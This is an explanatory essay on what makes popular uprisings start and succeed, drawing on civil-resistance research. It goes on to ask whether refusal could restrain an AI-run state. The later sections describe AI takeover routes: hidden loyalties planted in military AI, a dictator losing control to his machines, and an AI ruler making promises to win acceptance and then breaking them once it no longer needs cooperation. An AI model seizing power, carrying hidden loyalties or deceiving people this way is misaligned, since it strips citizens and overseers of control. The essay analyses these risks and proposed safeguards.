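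## When mass resistance begins and when it succeeds

Nobody can yet predict when an uprising will start, but researchers can compare the times and places where people rose up with those where they did not. They have mostly looked for causes in disappointed expectations, sudden and widely shared grievances, divisions among rulers, and people's means of coordinating, though none of these explains every case.

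### Disappointed expectations

Poverty alone is a weak predictor of revolt, since most poor people never rebel. In 1962 the American political scientist James Davies proposed that people rebel when a long improvement ends in a sharp setback. Suppose incomes in one country grow by 4% a year for twenty years and then fall by 10%, while incomes in another have never grown. People in the first country are still about twice as rich as they were at the start, but they had counted on further growth, so Davies would expect them to rebel first. Ted Gurr developed the idea in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He used the term "relative deprivation" for the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they can get.

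Tunisia in 2010 is a good example. The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor pointed out that Arab countries had expanded schooling very fast without creating enough jobs for graduates. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes similar frustration behind the youth protests of 2025. Youth unemployment was about 20% in Nepal and 35% in Morocco.

The theory explained the American race riots of the 1960s poorly. Seymour Spilerman found that riots were no more common in cities where Black residents were worse off compared with white residents, once he accounted for how many Black people lived there and whether the city was in the South. In Leipzig, too, political discontent did much more than economic discontent to bring people onto the streets in 1989.

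If Davies was right, an AI government that had delivered twenty good years might face more anger over one bad year than a government that nobody expected much from.

### A wrong that everyone learns of at once

Neighbours usually have different complaints about their government. One has waited months for a permit, another has paid a bribe, and neither wants to face the police alone. The political scientist Joshua Tucker argued in 2007 that a stolen election removes this difficulty, because millions of people learn of the same wrong on the same day and can expect many others to be angry. His theory fits the uprisings that followed disputed elections in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004.

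A price rise, a killing or a scandal can do the same. In Indonesia in 2025, people learned that members of parliament received a monthly housing allowance many times the minimum wage. Serbian students mobilised after part of a railway station collapsed in 2024, killing more than a dozen people, and they blamed corruption for the collapse. The English pupils graded by a formula also came to share a grievance at once, because they received their grades on the same morning.

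But many stolen elections don't lead to an uprising. After Belarus's disputed election of March 2006, protesters camped in the centre of Minsk for a few days until the police cleared them out. To know how much a scandal raises the chance of an uprising, researchers would also have to count the scandals that didn't lead to one.

An AI-governed society might have no elections to steal, but a faulty update that cut a million pensions overnight would endanger the government much more than the same number of errors spread over ten years.

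### Divided rulers

People may also wait for a sign that their rulers are weak. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it fairly clear that he would not send troops to save the communist governments of eastern Europe. East Germans had disliked their government long before then, so the change in Soviet policy helps to explain why they acted when they did.

Iran's revolution is hard to explain by divisions among rulers. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argued that the shah's state was not especially weak beforehand. It had money, American support and a large army that was still obeying orders, but Iranians came to believe the opposition was strong. If belief in an opening is enough, anyone who tries to predict revolutions by looking for real divisions among rulers will miss some. They will also raise false alarms, since almost every government has some rivalry at the top.

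### Phones and social networks

The most careful evidence on how protest starts comes from a study of mobile phones in Africa. *Liberation Technology* (2020), by Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei, compared areas with and without a signal between 1998 and 2012. Protests increased more in areas with coverage, mainly during economic downturns. Companies might have built masts first in places that were already restless. To account for this, Manacorda and Tesei also used differences in lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage, and the result held. People with phones responded more strongly both to bad economic news and to protests by others.

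Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network, in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). VK's founder had studied in St Petersburg, and its first users were fellow students, who then told friends back home. Cities that happened to send students there at the same time as him therefore adopted VK earlier than cities that sent them a few years before or after. When Russians protested against election fraud in December 2011, a city with 10% more VK users had about 19% more protesters.

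VK seems to have made it easier for existing opponents of the government to organise. It did not make people dislike the government, and if anything it made them slightly more supportive. An AI government's own popular messaging service could likewise increase support for the government while making it easier for its opponents to organise.

People can protest without such networks, so cutting them off does not always stop protests. Egypt's government shut down almost all internet and mobile service on 28 January 2011, and the demonstrations spread. One explanation is that people had to go outside to find out what was happening. In September 2025, Nepal's ban on most large social media platforms helped start the uprising that brought down its prime minister within a week.

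### When force ends protest and when it enlarges it

Rulers usually respond to mass movements with violence. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of Chenoweth's research, 80% of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 met some lethal force, as did 92% of those since 2007. In July 2024 the government of Bangladesh killed hundreds of protesters, and the outrage forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee in August. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing, and China has had no comparable movement since.

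The timing of repression may explain part of the difference. Christopher Sullivan used the Guatemalan police's secret files to compare repression of open protest with repression of the preparations for it, such as meetings and recruitment. Repressing open protest tended to increase it, while repressing the preparations reduced later protest. People who see police beat a crowd gain a new shared grievance, but few people notice when an organiser disappears before a protest begins.

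Fear also deters resistance only while people believe the threat. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov studied the Ukrainian communities that had suffered most in Stalin's famine of the early 1930s. When Moscow could punish them, these communities behaved more loyally towards it than others did, but when it could not, they behaved less loyally.

A government may survive for years even after its violence turns people against it. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, describes how Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in occupied East Timor in November 1991. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, broadcasters showed the film around the world, and the US Congress cut off military training for Indonesia the next year. The film may have brought a vote on independence sooner, but the East Timorese did not get one until 1999, after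 Indonesia's dictator had fallen.

Stephan and Chenoweth expected repression to help nonviolent campaigns on average, but they found no reliable effect. In their later statistical models, which also covered violent campaigns, repression clearly lowered the chance of success. Massacres that bring down governments are unusual, which is partly why they are famous.

### Counting successes and failures

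The 2008 article mainly compared nonviolent resistance with armed rebellion, using 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The researchers took the nonviolent cases from the scholarly literature and asked experts which ones were missing. They took the violent cases mainly from existing lists of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

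A campaign counted as nonviolent if it used mainly or only methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, and as violent if it used significant violence. It succeeded if it achieved its goals within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Major concessions counted as limited success, and anything less was a failure. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

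In their 2011 book, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan reached much the same conclusion with a stricter time limit of one year from the campaign's peak. They think nonviolent campaigns do better mainly because more people can join. A seventy-year-old or a parent of small children can stay home from work for a day but is unlikely to take up a rifle. A movement that attracts all sorts of people can disrupt more of the economy, and more soldiers and officials will have relatives in it.

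Young people's participation seems to matter most on the front line. In a study that Chenoweth and Cebul cite, nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 were more than twice as likely to succeed when people under 30 made up over half of the front line as when they made up less than a tenth. This could hinder opponents of a long-established AI government, because young people would be the most used to it.

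### Defection

Defection is the refusal of soldiers, police, officials or other supporters to go on serving a regime. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, police ignored an order to fire on them. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) recounts that some later explained they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. (A government with automated security forces would not have this weakness.)

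In Stephan and Chenoweth's model, large-scale defections by security forces multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by forty-six. They reported this as making success forty-six times more likely, but a campaign with a one-in-three chance could become at most three times likelier to succeed. If two campaigns fail for every one that succeeds without defections, the model implies about 23 successes for every failure with them. Leaving limited successes aside, the chance of success rises from 33% to 96%. The exact size of the effect is very uncertain because the calculation included only 94 nonviolent campaigns.

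It is also hard to tell whether soldiers bring down a government by refusing to shoot, or refuse because they can see it is about to fall and don't want to answer for a massacre. Security forces defected in only about 52% of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. In the others, other groups may have withdrawn their support. White business owners in South Africa began to back the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions hurt them, and professional associations helped to bring down Sudan's Omar al-Bashir in 2019.

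The researchers theorized that soldiers would desert a government more readily when the crowd was unarmed, but they found no reliable difference between nonviolent and violent campaigns in how often major defections occurred.

### The 3.5% rule

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no campaign had failed after at least 3.5% of a country's population took part at its peak. Activists adopted the figure as a target. It refers to the number of people at a single event, such as a demonstration or general strike, rather than the total across different days. In a country of 10 million, that means 350,000 people.

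The 3.5% rule has at least one clear exception. Chenoweth (2024) reports in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei as a failure. But most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. The largest Leipzig crowd in 1989 was about 2% of East Germany's population, although people were also marching in other cities.

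Chenoweth now calls the figure a rule of thumb that describes past movements. Good organisation and momentum often produced the huge crowds and may matter as much as the crowds themselves, so a movement that draws the crowds without them may still fail. Chenoweth also warns, according to the activist resource site Commons Library, that the movements behind the figure had never heard of it, so nobody knows whether it will hold for movements that aim for it.

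The rule also doesn't mean that a determined 3.5% can overrule everyone else. An AI government with 90% approval would have nearly three times that many opponents, but protesters in past movements usually had far more sympathisers at home. The data cover only attempts to remove a government or win a territory, so they don't show whether the rule holds for smaller aims, such as getting human caseworkers back into the housing office.

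### What may be missing from the data

History books will almost certainly record a failed armed rebellion with a thousand dead, but they may omit a nonviolent movement that police crush in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this as the major limitation of their study. Suppose they had found 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 53 succeeded, but missed another 50 that failed. The true success rate would then be 53 out of 150, or 35%. They would have had to miss about 104 failed campaigns for it to fall to 26%, the rate for violent campaigns.

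The data certainly omit some failed campaigns. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 Latin American campaigns that he thought belonged there. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth agreed that the first version of the data had left out some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

In a simple comparison, nonviolent campaigns have so far still succeeded more often than violent ones as more campaigns have been added to the data. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) used a larger collection with 325 nonviolent campaigns, about half of them from before 2000. Of the campaigns that had ended by 2019, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

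But a simple comparison can't show that nonviolence caused the difference. People may take up arms mostly where the government is so brutal that nothing else seems possible, and such governments are hard to remove by any method. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for this by including factors such as population, repression and how democratic the country was in eight statistical models. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran all eight. In three of them the effect of nonviolence could easily have been chance, although the book's table marked it as reliable. According to a footnote, the marks referred to the combined effect of nonviolence and the number of participants.

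Dworschak then took the most detailed model in which the effect was still reliable and added invented failures that resembled real ones. Adding one failed nonviolent campaign to the 134 campaigns in the model was usually enough to make the effect unreliable. This test is a little harsh, because the model compares campaigns with the same number of participants, and attracting more participants is the main way nonviolence is supposed to help. When he left participation out, the effect was stronger and less sensitive to missing failures, but an unmeasured difference between countries could still have explained it.

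Crabtree and Holbein (2026) report in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misstated some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. They conclude that the international data give no clear basis for saying nonviolence works substantially better than violence, but say this is not evidence that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

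The label "nonviolent" also causes difficulties, because about 40% of the campaigns given that label in Chenoweth's larger collection had a violent fringe, and violence may have contributed to some of their successes. Chenoweth replies that armed fringes appear to lower a movement's chances, while the effect of unarmed violence such as rioting is less clear. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, respond to another critic of the data, Alexei Anisin, and treat his objections as a reason to refine the research.

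*Resistance is not futile* (2026) finds that excluded ethnic groups have done better without violence than with it, although campaigns made up only of these groups succeed less often than those of privileged groups. This partly answers another common doubt about nonviolence, that it works only for people whom the rulers regard as their own.

### Why success has become rarer

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s. According to Chenoweth's 2020 article, fewer than 34% succeeded between 2010 and 2019. The success rate of armed campaigns fell even further, to 8%. In 2022 Chenoweth described nonviolent success rates as the lowest in more than a century. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces a revised version of the data, dates the decline from 2001. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, states that mass movements demanding democracy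 have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. That is a much higher failure rate than the 34% figure implies, so the Lab presumably counts different movements or sets a higher standard for success.

Some of the decline in success rates could come from gaps in the older records. A failed protest in a provincial capital now leaves thousands of videos online, while a similar failure in 1955 may have left no trace. If early failures are missing, the older success rates are too high and the fall since then is smaller than it looks. The number of new nonviolent campaigns also rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s, and some of these may have been weaker attempts that earlier organisers would not have risked. Chenoweth considered whether this growth explained the decline, but noted that armed campaigns had also become less successful even as they became rarer.

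Resistance movements have changed in ways that could hurt them. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers rely more on street demonstrations, which are easy to call on social media, and less on strikes, which hurt a government more. Social media also help the police to identify organisers. A violent fringe gives rulers an excuse to use force, and the share of nonviolent movements with one rose from about a third to more than half.

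Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke violence, remove officers whose loyalty they doubt, and train the rest not to hesitate. Some borrow forces from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia, whose soldiers were much less likely than Bahraini ones to have relatives in the crowd. In 2020 Chenoweth thought changes in the movements best explained the decline. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth gave more weight to the falling number of defections, especially among security forces.

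### Madagascar and Tanzania in 2025

Two uprisings in the autumn of 2025 began similarly but ended very differently. In Madagascar, young people began protesting in September over power cuts and water shortages. The protests were peaceful at first but became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. On 11 October, soldiers from an elite army unit called CAPSAT joined the crowds and urged other troops not to shoot. President Andry Rajoelina fled within days, and a CAPSAT colonel took power.

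In Tanzania, the authorities kept President Samia Suluhu Hassan's main rivals out of the election of 29 October, and young people began protesting on polling day. The government cut off the internet the same day, the security forces obeyed orders, and Chenoweth and Cebul put the death toll at more than a thousand. On 1 November the authorities declared that Hassan had won about 98% of the vote, and she remained president.

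Tanzanians had the sort of grievance that Tucker's theory treats as especially powerful, but they had no soldiers who would change sides. The comparison with Madagascar fits the research on defection, but the countries differ in many other ways. Madagascar's army had repeatedly put presidents in power, and CAPSAT had helped to install Rajoelina himself in 2009. How much the protesters won is also doubtful. By the definition in Stephan and Chenoweth's article, replacing a dictator without an election is only a limited success, and the colonel still had to get the water and electricity working.

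### How good the evidence is for each condition

| Condition | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| People can communicate and coordinate | Fairly strong for starting protest | Two studies used accidents of geography or history, but phones and networks mattered mostly where people already had a grievance |
| Many people get the same grievance at once | Moderate for starting protest | It precedes many uprisings, but few researchers count the grievances that led to nothing |
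| Rulers look divided or weak | Weak for starting protest | Weakness is easy to find afterwards and hard to recognise in advance |
| Life falls short of what people expected | Weak for starting protest | It fits some revolutions and failed for the American riots |
| Soldiers, officials or business leaders stop cooperating | Moderate for success | The link is very strong, but some people defect because the regime is already losing |
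| A large and varied part of the population takes part | Moderate for success, weak for 3.5% as a threshold | Big movements win more often, but people also join movements that look likely to win |
| The movement stays nonviolent | Weak to moderate for success | The difference in success rates is large, but it does not reliably survive statistical checks |

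## Whether resistance would work against an AI-run state

La Boétie thought people could bring down a tyrant by refusing to serve him, but this works only if he needs their service. A state that ran on AI might need much less of it. How much leverage people kept would depend on which jobs humans still had to do, and on whether humans ruled through the AI or the AI ruled by itself.

### What rulers lose when people refuse

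A strike deprives a ruler of labor. The shah of Iran's government was funded largely by oil, so it needed little tax from ordinary Iranians, but it did need the oil workers. They went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and by the end of the year exports had stopped. If AI systems and robots had run the wells and refineries, the same people could still have marched, but they would have had no work to withhold. Some jobs would probably take longer to automate, such as repairs in places robots can't reach, and the people who did them would have unusual power until machines could replace them.

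A tax boycott would deprive a government of less money if AI companies, rather than workers, paid most of the tax. If taxes on wages bring in 60% of a government's revenue and a boycott stops a fifth of that money, the government loses 12% of its revenue. If wage taxes bring in only 5%, the same boycott costs it 1%. Most employees could hardly join a boycott even now, because their employers deduct the tax before paying them. People who had lost their jobs to AI and lived on a public income would be in an even weaker position, since the government could withhold that income.

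A ruler may be unable to enforce orders that soldiers and officials refuse to carry out. Defections often accompany successful mass movements, but a single official acting quietly can also do a great deal. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in occupied Copenhagen, leaked the date the Nazis planned to start deporting Denmark's Jews, and most of them escaped to Sweden. An AI system given the same information would have warned nobody unless its training had led it to. Opponents of an automated state would have to look for that kind of help from the engineers who maintained it.

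Rulers can lose power when other leaders turn against them, as Nikita Khrushchev did in 1964 when other Soviet leaders agreed to remove him. A dictator with AI administrators and AI soldiers would need fewer powerful colleagues, though whoever controlled the AI for him could be a greater threat to him than any general.

People can easily exaggerate how much leverage the public has over a government, even without AI. The economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that no government could defy majority opinion for long, because the majority would overthrow it. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replies that wanting a ruler gone is different from being willing to fight him. One rebel hardly changes the outcome and faces harsh punishment if the revolt fails, so someone who wants Stalin dead may still sensibly work as his bodyguard. Most Soviet citizens were farmers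 who hated collectivization, but Stalin began forcing them into collective farms in 1928 and had virtually eliminated private farming by 1933, even though millions of people died. He let families keep small plots and a few animals, partly because the collective farms couldn't feed them, and he would have had less reason to make that concession if the farms had been automated.

### States that no longer need their citizens

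*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over governments without a coup or conspiracy. In its account, governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, but also because governments have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI met these needs, elections might continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring what people wanted.

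Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate anyway. AI officials would be cheaper and faster, and if the government could control them, they wouldn't take bribes or build up their own power. A country that kept human soldiers and administrators might also fall behind rivals that didn't. In the milder version of this future, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve. Politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. Citizens have little to protest about, even though they have lost most of their influence.

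The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxpayers. The Gulf monarchies fit the argument well, but Norway has produced oil since 1971 and is still a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when the oil arrived, so institutions formed while a state needs its people may outlast that need for some time. Pensioners are another encouraging case. Few of them could strike, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. But those governments still depend on working people, and there is no example of how a country treats its citizens when it needs none of them.

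*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause, whether from a law or a chip shortage, would keep governments dependent on people for longer.

### Seizing power with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some of the soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote it down within hours. Machines that obeyed only the president might have kept the lawmakers out.

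Davidson and his colleagues see three main ways in which AI could let a small group take power without broad cooperation:

- A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself, for example by replacing soldiers with machines that follow only his orders.
- A developer could hide a loyalty in systems that the army or the government later adopted without knowing about it.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

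They propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single group have sole access to the strongest ones. The first proposal would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. The permission to refuse has to be fairly narrow, because people can't fully control a machine that may disobey whenever it judges an order to be wrong. A ban on using force against parliament would be easier to check than a general permission for the system to use its own judgment.

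These takeovers would leave humans in charge, at least at first. If the new dictator could overrule the AI, the country would not strictly be an AI-governed society, and his opponents could use familiar methods, such as offering him a comfortable exile, turning his relatives against him or waiting for him to die. These methods might not work on an AI ruler, and destroying one computer might achieve little if copies ran elsewhere. But human dictators often refuse to give up power because they fear prison or revenge, and an AI might not. Its designers might even have trained it to step down when asked.

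A dictator who ruled through AI could also lose power to it. Once he had replaced his guards with machines, he would have nobody to protect him if the machines stopped obeying.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether AI helps governments prevent unrest. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about 3 million government contracts. It then identifies the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

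When unrest rose by one standard deviation, local agencies' purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. That leaves fewer officers on the street who might refuse an order.

The researchers used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Simply comparing places that had more of it with places that had less would have been misleading, because troubled places bought more. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether it also broke out in a given prefecture (an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings). They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already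 had more AI.

Weather favourable to unrest had less effect where police had bought more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, it raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, and AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

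No one controlled the weather, but the police chose how much AI to buy, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such differences, including past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders, and none explained the result. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, while nearly half were threats, for example to boycott something. The researchers also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

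People can still protest under heavy surveillance. In November 2022 crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. The police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of the protesters afterwards.

Facial recognition mainly identifies people who have already gone outside. Current AI could also read messages on a scale that no human secret police could manage, and find organisers before a protest began. In Sullivan's study of Guatemala, repression worked best at this stage. A government that succeeded in stopping organisers this early might see very few protests, however many people wanted it gone.

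### Rulers who die and heirs who lose their nerve

Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live more normally after Mao died. Caplan concludes that such regimes can last only if they solve the problem of succession. As long as freer countries exist, a regime that cuts its future leaders off from them risks falling behind, but leaders who know what life is like there may lose faith in their own system. He therefore thinks the greatest dangers are any technology that solves succession and any movement towards world government.

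In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that AI could manage succession by preserving a regime's ideology and aims in a system that persists after the founders die. He still considers it unlikely that one totalitarian power would dominate the world.

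Succession may be a weaker safeguard than this history suggests. Stalin and Mao were exceptionally brutal, so almost any successor would have been milder. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without becoming much freer. It is also unclear why heirs ease repression, as a reader points out to Caplan in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Stalin's colleagues had lived in fear of him and may have relaxed the terror partly to feel safe themselves, a motive an AI ruler might not have.

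But an AI ruler could have its own succession problem. It would need newer versions to keep up with rivals, and nobody can currently guarantee that a new model will keep the old one's aims. If it refused all updates, it would preserve its aims but gradually fall behind. Caplan described a similar dilemma for human regimes.

### What could still restrain an AI-run state

Citizens would have AI as well. Mobile phones and social networks have already made it easier for discontented people to organise, and an AI assistant could do more. It could have told thousands of Australians with Robodebt bills that others had received them too, then helped them appeal together. This would work much less well if people had to use an assistant that the government could monitor or control.

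AI also depends on buildings, electricity, cooling and a supply of chips, and for now people provide them. The machines that print the circuits on the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company, ASML. If its employees, or the technicians in the data centres, refused to work for an AI-run state, they could seriously harm it over time. Their leverage would shrink as robots became able to do their jobs. Shutting down the AI could hurt the public if it ran the hospitals and the water supply, so people might be reluctant to use their most powerful means of resistance.

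A country could also divide power between several AI systems from different developers, so that one could refuse to carry out what another ordered. This would protect people less if the systems had the same faults, and rival companies' chatbots have already shown a similar slant when answering in Chinese. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that checks and balances automatically work in favour of ordinary people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence laws and public attitudes. Competing AI systems might prevent each other from taking over while all of them disregarded what citizens wanted.

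An AI ruler might govern so well that few people wanted to resist. But the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. Citizens who couldn't remove an AI ruler would be in a similar position, since they could only hope that it kept governing well.

### How long refusal can work

A simple invented model can show how people's leverage might run out. Suppose a government gives in if it loses 10% of the work it needs. Humans do a share *h* of that work, and a share *p* of them refuse to do it, so the government loses *p* × *h*. To make it give in, the share who refuse has to be at least

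*p* = 0.10 / *h*

| Share of the work that humans do | Share of human workers who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | Not enough even if all refuse |

If AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year, the required share rises from 10% to 20% in the first five years, then from 20% to 100% in the next four. A union that saw little change in the early years could easily think it had plenty of time.

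Some jobs matter far more than others. If the last 5% of human workers included the engineers who kept the electricity on, a few thousand people could still stop the state, much as oil workers did in Iran. The public's leverage would then pass to this small group before disappearing. The government could try to keep the group happy with high pay, and everyone else would depend on those workers being willing to risk their jobs for the public.

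An AI ruler would therefore need acceptance most at the beginning, when people could still stop it if enough of them refused to cooperate. During that period it would have good reasons to persuade people, make concessions and promise that they could change their minds later. Once it no longer needed their cooperation, it could survive their hatred, and only its own aims or outside pressure would make it keep its promises.

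If the "failure by success" forecast is right, people will have little desire to refuse while they still can. They would have to spend money to keep that option before they saw much need for it, for example on human soldiers and enough caseworkers to run the benefits office. Other countries might gain an advantage by saving that money.

Some organisations do make an effort to maintain old skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly in case satellite navigation failed. A benefits office could switch off its AI for one month a year and have caseworkers decide claims. Claimants would wait longer for their money that month, but the city would learn whether it could still manage without the AI.
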